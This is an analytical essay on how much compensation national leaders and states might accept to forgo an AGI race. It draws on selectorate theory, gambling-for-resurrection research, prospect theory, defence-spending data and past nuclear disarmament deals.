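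Restraint is cheaper to buy from a ruler who depends on a small coalition. Giving 1,000 insiders a million dollars each costs a billion dollars, while giving 100 million voters 10,000 dollars each costs a trillion. A dictator might therefore sell restraint for far less than the country loses by it. But the payment would also help the dictator stay in power, so it is unclear whether anyone should make it.

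AGI might also free a ruler from needing a coalition. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of elites or the public. The ruler in the example would save at most the 10 percent of revenue that now goes to supporters. The greater gain would be an end to coups, which no foreign payment can provide. That gain still has an upper limit, as a country's safety does.

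Selectorate theory deals less well with revolts by people who have no formal say, and these have brought down many dictators. A ruler who fears a popular revolt more than a move by insiders has to satisfy more people than the winning coalition, and would want more in return for restraint if restraint made the country noticeably poorer.

### Office as a threshold

Once a leader has enough support to stay in office, more support adds little, and a leader who is far short of enough gains little from a bit more. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, turn this into a utility function. Two leaders are in a dispute whose outcome x runs from 0, the worst for the first leader's country, to 1, the best. Each of the n members of that country's selectorate backs the leader with probability x, and the leader stays if more than half do. The leader cares only about staying, and the chance of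 that is approximately

Φ(√n × (x − ½))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The table uses their illustrative value of 200 for n.

| Outcome for the country | Leader's chance of staying | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | |
| 0.4 | 8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 42 |
| 0.6 | 92% | 42 |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 8 |

The curve is convex below 0.5, where the leader seeks risk, and concave above it, where the leader avoids risk. Goemans and Fey stress that this pattern comes from the rule for keeping office, not from the leader's temperament.

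Suppose an agreement to stop racing would leave a struggling leader's country at 0.4, while racing offers an even chance of ending at 0.6 or 0.1. The race averages 0.35, so the country does better under the agreement. But the leader has an 8 percent chance of staying in office under the agreement and a 46 percent chance with the race (half of 92 percent, plus almost nothing), so the leader races. A leader whose country was already at 0.6 would turn down even a fair gamble between 0.8 and 0.4, because it would cut the chance of staying in office from 92 percent to 54 percent.

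The struggling leader would give up the race only for a sure outcome of at least 0.49, which is well above the race's average outcome. The country would accept less. But the leader's minimum hardly depends on the size of the prize, because the leader only needs an outcome good enough to stay in office and gains little from anything better. If victory meant a perfect outcome of 1 instead of 0.6, the minimum would rise only to 0.50. Even a leader who was 99 percent sure of a perfect victory would settle for 0.66.

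The leader's attitude to catastrophe is more worrying. A leader who sees losing office as no better than extinction, and who has an 8 percent chance of staying, would accept up to a 92 percent risk of catastrophe in a race that otherwise guaranteed office. If the leader values a comfortable retirement at 60 percent of being in office, the limit falls to 37 percent. These are extreme cases, since most leaders also care about their families and countries, but they suggest that a guarantee of safety after leaving office could be one of the easiest parts of a deal to offer.

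Goemans and Fey also let leaders design their own gambles, for instance by trying a new weapon, as long as the average outcome stays the same. When that average is 0.4, the best design gives the leader a 62 percent chance of staying in office. To prevent the gamble, a rival leader would have to offer a settlement worth at least 0.52, which is the compensation price. But the rival leader has supporters too and may lose office by offering that much, so may not dare to offer it even if the country could bear the loss.

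### The record on gambling for resurrection

Political scientists call this behaviour gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models a leader who knows more than the voters about how a foreign war is likely to go. Voters who remove leaders for losing wars discourage reckless ones from starting them. But the same threat gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to continue, because voters would remove them for accepting defeat now and can do nothing worse if they lose later.

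Goemans and Fey's main case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction. Germany's leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the First World War. Goemans and Fey argue that they went ahead because they were desperate for a peace good enough to satisfy the people who kept them in power. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were and still wouldn't offer terms that might have prevented the gamble. The United States entered the war in April, and Germany lost. The case fits the model well, but the German naval staff had also promised that the submarines would defeat Britain within about five months. Leaders who believed that forecast could have made the same choice without being unusually willing to take risks.

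In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans uses case studies and statistics on past wars to compare types of government. He argues that democracies and dictatorships both tend to withdraw from wars they aren't winning, democracies to appease the public and dictatorships to avoid giving their internal enemies an opening. Mixed regimes, which exclude much of the population from power without fully suppressing it, are more likely to fight on. Their leaders can expect exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat, so a total defeat would be little worse for them.

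Prorok (2013) argues that leaders whom the public blames for a civil war expect worse punishment for losing it, and so have more reason to prolong it. If the same is true of an AI race, a president who had staked a reputation on winning would demand more to stop than a successor who could blame the race on someone else.

In *Peace Through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans instead found that leaders who were more likely to lose office started fewer international conflicts. In their 2011 book *Leaders and International Conflict*, which covers more than 80 years of conflicts, they explain this by how leaders expect to lose office. A leader who expects to lose an election has little to gain from a war and could lose a pleasant retirement. A leader who expects a coup or a revolution has much less to lose and is more likely to start a conflict.

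*War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) also found that, in 48 democracies with term limits, leaders in their final term were more likely to start conflicts than leaders who could run again. Gambling for resurrection doesn't explain this, because a final-term leader can't win another term. Voters may restrain leaders who need their votes, or leaders near the end of their time in office may take risks for their place in history. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) reconciles some of these findings in a selectorate model where democratic leaders generally avoid disputes but gamble when their risk of removal is unusually high.

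The evidence supports a narrower claim than the threshold model makes. Leaders gamble when they expect to lose office and to suffer badly afterwards, and ordinary electoral trouble doesn't seem to be enough. An American president who loses an election can expect to retire safely. A Chinese leader has less assurance of that, though Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao both retired without going to prison. An AGI race is also a slow way to stay in office. AGI that may arrive in five years doesn't help a leader who expects a coup next year, unless announcing the race rallies supporters. So gambling for resurrection probably adds little to the price in Washington or Beijing in normal times, but it could add a lot in a severe domestic crisis if AGI seemed close.

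### Losses and the starting point

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people who don't hold office. In their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered one group a choice between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Four in five took the sure sum. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent chose the gamble, even though its average loss was larger, at 3,200. They concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before, and losses matter more than equal gains.

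Prospect theory and the threshold model both predict risk-taking in bad times, but they differ on the point at which a leader's attitude to risk changes. Consider a dictator who is completely secure in power but whose country has just fallen from first place in AI to second. The threshold model predicts caution, while prospect theory predicts that the dictator will gamble to regain first place if he still thinks of it as normal. The two models also suggest different remedies. More compensation can lift an endangered leader over the threshold, but a leader who feels cheated of first place may respond better to a treaty that presents second place as parity.

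Kahneman and Tversky's subjects answered hypothetical questions about modest sums, while a government has advisers, time to deliberate and rivals to consider. Their result is therefore good evidence about individual judgement but only suggestive about cabinets. In an AGI negotiation, a leader's reference point would also be hard to know in advance, and without it prospect theory can explain almost any choice afterwards.

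### Rulers who would rather not have the technology

Insecurity can also make rulers refuse technology. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) that elites sometimes block innovations that would make their countries richer, because the change would also make the elites easier to replace. They point out that in the nineteenth century the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back railways and factories for fear that industry might bring political unrest, while the governments of Britain and Germany let industry grow.

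Suppose a ruler values office at ten times a year's revenue, and a technology would bring in one extra year's revenue in total. The ruler gains from blocking the technology if it raises the chance of losing office by more than about ten percentage points. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites block innovation when they have some protection from competitors but could lose it, and they are more likely to block when office is worth more to them. Firmly entrenched elites have little reason to block because innovation barely endangers them, and elites who face strong competition don't block because rivals would replace them for failing to modernise.

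A ruler in that middle position might need no payment to stop developing AGI, and might even pay for an agreement that stopped everyone. But Acemoglu and Robinson also find that foreign threats make elites less willing to block new technology, since a backward country may lose a war. A ruler who privately dreads AGI could therefore race as hard as anyone while a rival is racing, then ask for very little once the rival agrees to stop.

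How far this applies to AGI depends on whom the technology would strengthen. Emperors feared railways and factories because they brought workers together in cities and made new people rich. If AGI replaces workers, soldiers and informers, as in Bostrom and colleagues' surveillance scenario, rulers would depend less on all of them. Since 2023, China's government has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", but it also subsidises the industry. It seems to expect to control the technology, and a government that expects this would want compensation for giving it up.

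### Aims that a small share can satisfy

Bostrom and colleagues call a value resource-satiable if a finite amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely. Their example is a guaranteed income of 40,000 dollars a year for everyone on Earth, plus excellent healthcare and entertainment. They calculate that this would take 5 percent of world output if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, which is about six doublings. Someone who cares only a little about ending poverty could then end it at a cost they would barely notice.

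A government whose aims are all of this kind should prefer a modest guaranteed share of AGI's proceeds to a chance at everything. If 1 percent of the world's output after AGI would satisfy it completely, a sure 1 percent is better than an even chance of 100 percent. But if AGI were banned, there would be no vast surplus to share, and the same aims would take a much larger part of a much smaller economy. Satiable aims therefore do more to make a slow, shared project acceptable than to make a ban acceptable.

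Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that power also has rapidly diminishing utility for most people. They say most of us would much rather be sure of power over one life, our own, than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so the preference implies concave utility. This is a fair description of ordinary people, but we can infer much less from it about rulers, who have usually spent decades seeking power over others. A firm promise of non-interference at home would give a ruler with the ordinary preference most of what victory could. A ruler who valued power over each additional life equally would need a treaty to provide as much control over other people as the race does on average, and no treaty partner would agree to that.

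### Aims that grow with the budget

Some aims don't run out. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, discusses the idea that people's preferences have two parts,

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on a cause. The self-interested part f is concave, and g is roughly linear. A poor person of this type spends everything on x. As wealth grows, another dollar on x adds less and less, until a dollar for the cause adds more. From that point every extra dollar goes to the cause, even if the person cares about it only slightly.

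This greatly affects the price. Suppose a ruler has logarithmic utility for ordinary national spending, measured in multiples of present income, and gets 0.01 units of utility from each multiple spent on the cause. The ruler spends nothing on the cause until the country is 100 times richer. The table gives the certainty equivalent of an even chance of getting either the prize or present income.

| Prize (multiples of present income) | Ordinary spending only | With a slight linear cause |
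|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 320 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4,820 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 499,820 |

For the largest prize, caring even slightly about the cause makes the ruler demand almost as much to give up the gamble as someone whose utility was linear from the start. This holds even if the ordinary part of the ruler's utility has a ceiling. With a gamma of 2, an even chance of a million or 1 was worth only 2.00 without the cause, and adding the same slight concern for it raises that to about 499,960.

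The ruler's present behaviour wouldn't reveal this, because both versions of the ruler choose the same budgets, arms purchases and treaties at any income a country has ever had. Past conduct can show that a government's aims saturate over the ordinary range of incomes, but it can't rule out a small linear aim that would dominate at AGI's scale. This is the most serious objection to using historical evidence to estimate the price at which a state would give up the AGI gamble.

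Selectorate theory suggests where such an aim would matter. A democratic leader spends most of the money on keeping voters content and has little left for a personal cause. A dictator with a small coalition can keep much more and spend it at will. A selfish dictator may therefore be the cheapest ruler to compensate, while a dictator with a mission may be the most expensive.

An aim without a limit need not be a good one. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions endless temples to a favoured god, and people who might collect cosmic resources the way others collect stamps. But most political ideologies have goals that a government could fully achieve. The Chinese Communist Party's target of "national rejuvenation" by 2049 concerns one country's wealth, strength and territory, so it is closer to a satiable value than to an ambition to spread socialism across the galaxy. A creed whose aim is ever more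 believers would have no such end point.

Intuition also provides some evidence that people's moral aims have a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future of a hundred billion free and happy people with very little suffering. By common-sense intuition, no better future could justify trading a guarantee of this one for a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of the better future and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. Anyone who shares this intuition doesn't value good futures in proportion to their size. But the choice is imaginary, and rulers may not share the intuition.

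The desire for a legacy is harder to classify. A leader who wants to be remembered as the greatest in the nation's history wants to rank first, and no rank is higher. They could also pursue that without racing to build AGI. In his final term, Ronald Reagan signed the 1987 treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, and historians count it among his main achievements. For a leader with this ambition, public credit for an agreement could replace a good deal of the money otherwise needed to secure it.

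### A ruler's own life, and the stars

A ruler might want AGI in order to live longer. In September 2025 a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both in their seventies, talking about organ transplants and the chance that people could live to 150 this century. One conversation doesn't establish that this motive shapes policy, but any leader who had it would care when AGI arrived. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care a lot about their own survival will judge a path to superintelligence by whether it comes soon enough to save them. A ten-year pause would reduce this hope only slightly for a leader of 45 but may end it for a leader of 75. However, they add that people who care much less about the distant future might prefer to wait until they are close to death, since the arrival of superintelligence could briefly raise everyone's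 risk of dying.

The price of a pause therefore depends on a ruler's age and health as well as on the country's interests, and it can change overnight when a new ruler takes over. Extra money can't replace extra years of life for a ruler any more than it can for the public, as earlier sections showed. In a democracy, however, a leader would struggle to win over a coalition of millions by citing his or her own lifespan, unless they would also receive the life-extending treatment.

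Very long lives would also change how people value distant rewards. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could eventually reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. Almost nobody plans around them today, because settlement would take so long. Someone who expected to be alive to enjoy them would have a selfish reason to take them into account. Anyone who already gives full weight to the far future would also have reason to do so.

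A ruler who valued each star equally would value even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^20 stars as much as a guaranteed 100 billion, and no country has anything comparable to trade. But rivals could agree to divide the stars. Suppose two evenly matched states both value resources linearly, and a race between them has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Racing would give each state an expected 45 percent of the resources. A treaty to carry out a careful joint project with no such risk and split the resources equally would give each 50 percent, so neither would need further compensation.

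Such a promise is hard to make binding. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim celestial bodies as territory, but it has no means of stopping a country that is far stronger than the rest. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a more stable social order or better ways of making commitments could eventually let people rely on promises about the very distant future. A ruler deciding now would have to discount the half share by the chance that the other side would one day take it back. In the example, racing becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 10 percent.

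## What defence budgets show about the exchange of wealth for security

Governments exchange wealth for security every year when they set their defence budgets. If a country with an income of 100 raises its defence spending from 3 to 4, its people have 1 less to consume, so the government must think the added security is worth at least 1. If it then stops at 4, it must think the security that a further 1 would buy is worth less than 1. Because these choices cost money, they are better evidence of how much governments value security than speeches about dominance or peace.

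We can't infer a price for safety from a budget without also knowing how much safety the money buys. If the extra 1 percent of income lowers the yearly chance of war by one percentage point, the government values avoiding a war at one year's income or more. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the same decision implies a value of ten years' income or more.

### Other reasons for a budget to change

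A defence budget can grow even if the government cares no more about safety than before. A neighbour may have become more dangerous, so each unit of arms prevents more harm. The country may have become richer, so the same spending is a smaller sacrifice. Arms may also have become more expensive. Western sanctions have raised Russia's procurement costs, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), so some of the increase in Russia's budget buys no extra security.

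Domestic politics also affects military spending. In some Middle Eastern countries, the military budget provides income for officers and their political patrons. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth*, a study of five great powers, considers ambition, fear and legitimacy as motives for higher military spending. We can infer how much a state values safety only from the part of its budget motivated by fear.

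The sacrifice can also be smaller than the budget suggests. Britain has paid for part of its increase by cutting foreign aid, and Germany now exempts military spending above 1 percent of GDP from its limit on government borrowing, which leaves part of the cost to future taxpayers. It still seems reasonable to treat the money as a cost. Some economists have argued that military spending speeds up growth in countries under serious threat, but Cevik and Ricco, in *No buck for the bang*, found no significant direct benefit to growth in a large panel of countries from 1984 to 2014.

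### Current shares of income

SIPRI estimates world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 percent of world GDP, the highest share since 2009. The table compares 2025 with 2016.

| | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 | Change in spending after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.2% | 2.5% | +41% |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% | +11% |
| China (estimate) | 1.7% | 1.7% | +62% |
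| Russia (estimate) | 5.4% | 7.5% | +96% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% | +118% |
| Ukraine (estimate) | 3.7% | 40% | +1,501% |

American military spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine. SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor, so the fall doesn't show that Washington felt it had enough security. Business Today's *Global military spending hits record $2.89 trillion* reports that Congress has approved more than 1 trillion dollars for 2026, and that President Trump's latest proposal could raise the total to 1.5 trillion in 2027.

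A government whose need for security was nearly satisfied would spend a falling share of its income on defence as the country grew richer. SIPRI's figures allow a rough test. China's military spending and its economy grew at about the same rate between 2016 and 2025, so each extra 1 percent of income went with about 1 percent more military spending. The same calculation gives about 0.8 percent for India and 0.5 percent for the United States. Germany's military spending more than doubled while its economy grew by only a few percent, so income can't explain the increase.

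The Indian and American figures look like mild saturation, but they measure the effect of income only if the threats to each country stayed the same. A constant share like China's is also consistent with different values of gamma. In the simplest contest success function described earlier, a country with logarithmic utility would keep its share constant if its rivals' arms grew as fast as its own economy. A country with a gamma of 2 would keep its share roughly constant if its rivals' arms didn't grow at all, provided it already far outspent them, because each extra dollar spent on arms would add less safety but also reduce its utility less. Neither case fits China exactly, since American military spending grew much more slowly than China's economy and is still 2.8 times China's. We can't infer gamma from a country's defence share without knowing what its rivals spent.

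China is also still building up its forces, even though its share has stayed constant. Its military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, the longest run in SIPRI's records.

### After the Cold War, and in total war

The best case for saturation comes from the end of the Cold War. The United States cut its defence spending from about 6 percent of GDP in the mid-1980s to about 3 percent in 2000. World spending also fell, according to SIPRI data cited in Conversable Economist's *snapshots of global defense spending* (2026). The US economy was growing, so the country could easily have afforded to keep spending 6 percent and build an enormous lead over every other country, but it preferred to use the money for other things. A government that always wanted more power would have been very unlikely to make that choice.

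But the United States also made these cuts because its rival, the Soviet Union, had collapsed. It still had much stronger forces than anyone else, so it could save money and keep its lead. The episode therefore supports only the claim that the US government wanted a limited amount of security at a given level of danger. It doesn't show how much the government would have paid to keep its lead if a new rival had been catching up.

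Governments give up far more in total war. Mark Harrison estimates in *The Economics of World War II* (1998) that military spending in 1943 was about 42 percent of national income in the United States, 55 percent in Britain and 70 percent in Germany. The US share fell below 4 percent by 1948, then rose to about 14 percent in 1953, during the Korean War. Changes in income are much too small to explain these swings. Governments seem to have been responding to rivals, and to have been content with modest forces whenever the danger passed.

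Ukraine is the only country with a comparable share today. Its military spending in 2025 was 40 percent of GDP and 63 percent of all government spending. However, its partners gave or lent it 52.2 billion dollars in budget support, about a quarter of its GDP, so Ukrainians gave up consumption worth much less than 40 percent of GDP. They also suffered losses that budgets don't record, above all the dead and wounded.

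### NATO's 5 percent target

European states are rearming both because they fear a rival and because an ally is pressing them to. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core defence and up to 1.5 percent for related spending, such as protecting infrastructure. They will review their progress in 2029. According to NATO (2026), the European members and Canada raised their defence spending from 1.4 percent of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3 percent in 2025. *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian research institute ICDS, gives an expected figure of 2.53 percent for 2026.

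Progress varies greatly between countries. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) forecasts that five members will reach the 3.5 percent part in 2026 and 17 will reach the 1.5 percent part. ICDS names the five as Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece, with Lithuania highest at 5.33 percent. Slovenia is lowest at 1.61 percent, and Spain still opposes the 5 percent target. EFE's *Rutte insta a aliados a intentar alcanzar el objetivo del 5 %* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, urged every member to adopt a credible plan and ideally to reach the target before 2035.

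Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) notes that members agreed to the target under pressure from Trump. They are therefore partly buying continued American protection, which may be worth more to them than the weapons. The earlier 2 percent target shows how such a promise can distort budgets. The German broadcaster DW listed ten members that had reported spending between 2.00 and 2.05 percent of GDP in 2025. Revised figures from ICDS put three of them, Czechia, Slovenia and Albania, below 2 percent. Ten governments are very unlikely to have independently found that more security stopped being worth its cost at almost exactly 2 percent.

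SIPRI warns that the vague limits of the 1.5 percent category also encourage creative accounting, citing Italy's reported attempt to count a bridge to Sicily. The rise in European spending is good evidence that governments feel less safe than they did in 2014, but the target is weak evidence of how much they value each percentage point of safety.

### How spending responds to danger

Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000 to separate the effect of danger on military spending from the effect of income. They first estimated how likely each pair of countries was to enter a fatal militarised dispute, meaning a clash that kills at least one person, using factors such as the two sides' power and how democratic they were. They then combined these estimates into a total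 predicted risk for each country and tested how well it explained military spending, after allowing for arms races, friendly countries' spending, actual conflicts, civil war, democracy and national output.

One study found that when a country's risk rises by one percentage point, its military spending rises by 3 percent. The increase is 3 percent of the military budget, so a country that spends 2.5 percent of its GDP on defence would raise that to about 2.58 percent.

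Predicted risk has an advantage over a count of actual clashes, because a country's arms might themselves deter or provoke a clash. But some factors that predict conflict could also affect spending for other reasons. For example, a powerful country might get into more disputes and also keep large forces for prestige.

The estimate also seems too small to explain Europe's recent rearmament. Germany roughly doubled its defence share between 2016 and 2025. If each percentage-point rise in Germany's yearly chance of a fatal dispute increased that share by 3 percent, compounded, the doubling would require a rise of about 25 points, which is hard to believe. German leaders probably worry less about the chance of a fatal dispute than about how destructive a war with Russia would be and whether the United States would help them. A measure that counts a border skirmish and an invasion as the same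 event would miss both concerns.

### Allies who let others pay

A low defence budget can mean that a country gets its security from another country. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). If an ally's weapons protect the whole alliance, each member benefits from them whether it pays or not. The largest member has the most to protect, so it buys the most, and the smaller members may then find that they already have enough protection.

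Suppose each country wants the alliance's total forces to be worth 3 percent of its own income. A country with an income of 100 wants forces worth 3 and buys them. Its ally has an income of 10 and wants forces worth 0.3, so it spends nothing and is still protected by forces ten times as large as it wanted. Both countries value security equally in proportion to their income, even though the smaller one's spending makes it look as if it hardly values security.

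Olson and Zeckhauser found some support for this in NATO's figures for 1964, when members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of them on defence (the rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match). Todd Sandler and John Forbes argued in 1980 that smaller members had less opportunity to free-ride after NATO came to rely more on conventional forces in the late 1960s, because a tank division protects the place where it is stationed far more than it protects distant allies. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer found in 2015 that most of NATO's smaller members did free-ride, but that how much they did so did not depend on their size.

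The latest figures contradict the original prediction more directly. ICDS expects the United States to spend 3 to 3.5 percent of its GDP on defence in 2026, a smaller share than any of the three Baltic states, which have far smaller economies but border Russia. A country's exposure to attack now seems to matter more than its size. The free-riding theory still helps explain why spending rises when American protection becomes less certain. SIPRI's Diego Lopes da Silva gives that uncertainty as one reason Australia, Japan and the Philippines are spending more, as quoted in The Insider's *SIPRI report shows Russia’s military spending rose to $190 billion in 2025*.

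Countries also give things in exchange for protection that don't appear in any budget, such as hosting foreign bases or following an ally's foreign policy. *Explaining the Relationship between Foreign Policy Substitution* notes that political scientists disagree about whether alliances replace a country's own arms or complement them. If alliances replace arms, the 0.9 percent of GDP that Belgium spent on defence in 2016 is a poor guide to what Belgians would have paid to stay independent. A protected country's defence budget is only a lower bound on the value it places on security, and may be far below the true value.

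### A rough exchange rate

We can turn the result from Nordhaus and colleagues into an exchange rate between income and risk. Military spending averages 2.5 percent of GDP worldwide, so a 3 percent increase costs 0.075 percent of GDP. If that money exactly cancels the extra percentage point of risk that prompted it, the government must value avoiding one point of risk at 0.075 percent of GDP at least. For the United States, 3 percent of the 2025 military budget is about 29 billion dollars.

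This rate is very uncertain. If the money removes only a quarter of the extra danger, the government has paid four times as much for each point. The lowest effect that rounds to 3 percent, combined with China's defence share and fully effective spending, gives 0.04 percent of GDP per point. The highest such effect, combined with the American share and spending that removes a quarter of the danger, gives 0.43 percent. This tenfold range reflects only rounding and assumptions, and sampling error in the regression would widen it.

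At the central rate, avoiding an otherwise certain fatal dispute is worth about 7.5 percent of a year's GDP. That can't be the value of independence, because very few fatal disputes in the period studied ended with a country losing it, as South Vietnam did for good in 1975 and Kuwait did for seven months in 1990 and 1991. Suppose a government spends money to prevent disputes only because it fears conquest. The central rate then implies that independence is worth 7.5 years' income if one fatal dispute in a hundred leads to conquest, or 75 years' income if one in a thousand does. There have been too few conquests to know which frequency is closer.

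The result for large risks also depends on how we extend the estimate. If each extra point of danger adds 3 percent of the original budget, going from no risk to certain conflict raises a country's defence spending from 2.5 to 10 percent of GDP. If the increases compound, spending rises to about 48 percent. The two methods give nearly the same answer for a rise of five points, so it is hard to choose between them using evidence from small risks. Ukraine's 40 percent is closer to the second figure, but a single country with so much foreign funding isn't enough to show which method is right.

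A defence budget shows what a government will pay for security, but the price of giving up an AGI gamble is the compensation it would accept for having less security. Even a precise figure for independence would therefore not give that price. The compensation can be more than the country's entire income, which is the most it could pay. The table shows the difference, assuming that utility from security adds to utility from income. It treats the share of income a country gives up for security as the minimum value of that security, and gives the smallest rise in income that would make up for going without it.

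| Share of income given up | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | Gamma of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (United States, 2025) | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 7.5% (Russia, 2025) | 7.5% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% (Ukraine, 2025, ignoring aid) | 40% | 67% | 200% |
| 55% (Britain, 1943) | 55% | 122% | no amount is enough |

The amount a state would pay to avoid a small risk is therefore a good guide to the amount it would accept to bear it, but the two can differ greatly when the threat is to its independence. At a gamma of 2, if a state would give up half its income or more to stay independent, losing independence would reduce its utility by at least as much as unlimited wealth could increase it, so no finite payment could compensate it.

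## What states have accepted for giving up weapons and territory

Governments have occasionally given up a whole weapons programme or province in one deal. These trades resemble an AGI agreement more closely than a small change in a defence budget does, because the seller can't easily get back what it gives up. A government's price is no higher than what it expected to receive from a deal it accepted, and higher than any offer it refused while believing the buyer would pay.

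### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic and 2,500 tactical nuclear warheads on its territory, the third largest arsenal in the world. It sent the tactical warheads to Russia by May 1992, and it sent the strategic ones between 1994 and 1996 under an agreement that the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed in January 1994 (Pifer, 2011, *The Trilateral Process*).

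Russia paid Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads by sending reactor fuel for the strategic ones and agreeing to write off 400 to 520 million dollars of Ukraine's debt for the tactical ones. The United States promised at least 175 million dollars to help destroy missiles, silos and bombers, and its contribution eventually passed 300 million, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

The first deliveries allow a rough estimate of the fuel's value. Russia was to send 100 tons while Ukraine handed over at least 200 warheads, and the United States was buying similar fuel from Russia for roughly 800,000 dollars a ton. At that ratio and price, the fuel for all 1,900 strategic warheads was worth about 760 million dollars. Debt relief and dismantling money bring the total to about 1.5 billion dollars, or 3 percent of Ukraine's 1994 GDP. The dismantling money only covered a cost that disarmament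 created, so Ukraine's net gain was a little over 2 percent of GDP.

Ukraine accepted little in return, but the arsenal was less useful than its size suggests. Launching a missile required orders from both Moscow and Kyiv, and Russia had removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage. Pifer calls the arsenal "a wasting asset", and many of the weapons would wear out by the end of the 1990s. Ukrainian officers thought maintaining a nuclear force would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. Keeping the weapons would also have damaged relations with the West, and few people expected a major war with Russia.

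Even Ukraine's ownership of the nuclear weapons it gave up was disputed, and sellers usually have to accept less when their ownership is in doubt. Meduza's *Trump envoy claims nukes Ukraine gave up under Budapest Memorandum were ‘Russia’s’* (2025) reports that the envoy, Richard Grenell, said the weapons had never been Ukraine's. Pifer, who helped negotiate the memorandum, replied that they were ex-Soviet and that Ukraine alone had custody of the warheads in storage.

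Ukraine wanted protection as well as money. CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* lists security guarantees among the main questions Ukraine wanted settled, along with the uranium and the cost of dismantling. Ukraine proposed a treaty, but American officials refused. Instead, in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators had insisted on the English word "assurance", which sounds weaker than "guarantee", though Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both.

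Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025) reports that on the Budapest Memorandum's 31st anniversary, Ukraine's foreign minister said his country no longer trusted such promises.

### Programmes given up without payment

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction around the end of 1989, and no one paid it to disarm. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the white government was preparing to share power with people it didn't want to have the bomb. South Africa benefited greatly from the end of sanctions, but other countries had imposed them mainly because of apartheid. Its price for disarming was zero or below because it no longer had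 much use for the weapons.

Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes, though neither had built a bomb. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, without being paid to. This is the closest historical case to mutual restraint. But relations had already improved a great deal, and neither country had ever been likely to conquer the other.

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. The United States threatened to withhold loans for power reactors and to reconsider the alliance, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan stopped similar work under American pressure in the late 1970s, then secretly resumed it. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist told the CIA, the United States made Taiwan shut down the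 reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

Neither South Korea nor Taiwan received a payment that we could express as a share of national income. They kept the American protection and nuclear fuel they already had and could have lost. South Korea got the better terms, since it has a defence treaty and American troops on its soil. Taiwan lost its treaty in 1980 and has only a US law that provides for arms sales and leaves open whether the United States would fight. Taiwan's acceptance is therefore better evidence of its dependence on one supplier than of how much it valued a bomb.

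Libya had no nuclear weapons, but in December 2003 it agreed to give up uranium-enrichment equipment, much of it still in crates, along with a nuclear weapon design, its longer-range missiles and its chemical weapons. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and released about 1.3 billion dollars of frozen Libyan assets, about 4 percent of Libya's GDP. But the end of the sanctions also required Libya to pay about 1.1 billion dollars to the families of those killed in the Lockerbie bombing. The main benefits to Libya were the return of Western oil companies and a smaller risk of attack, which must have looked valuable nine months after the invasion of Iraq.

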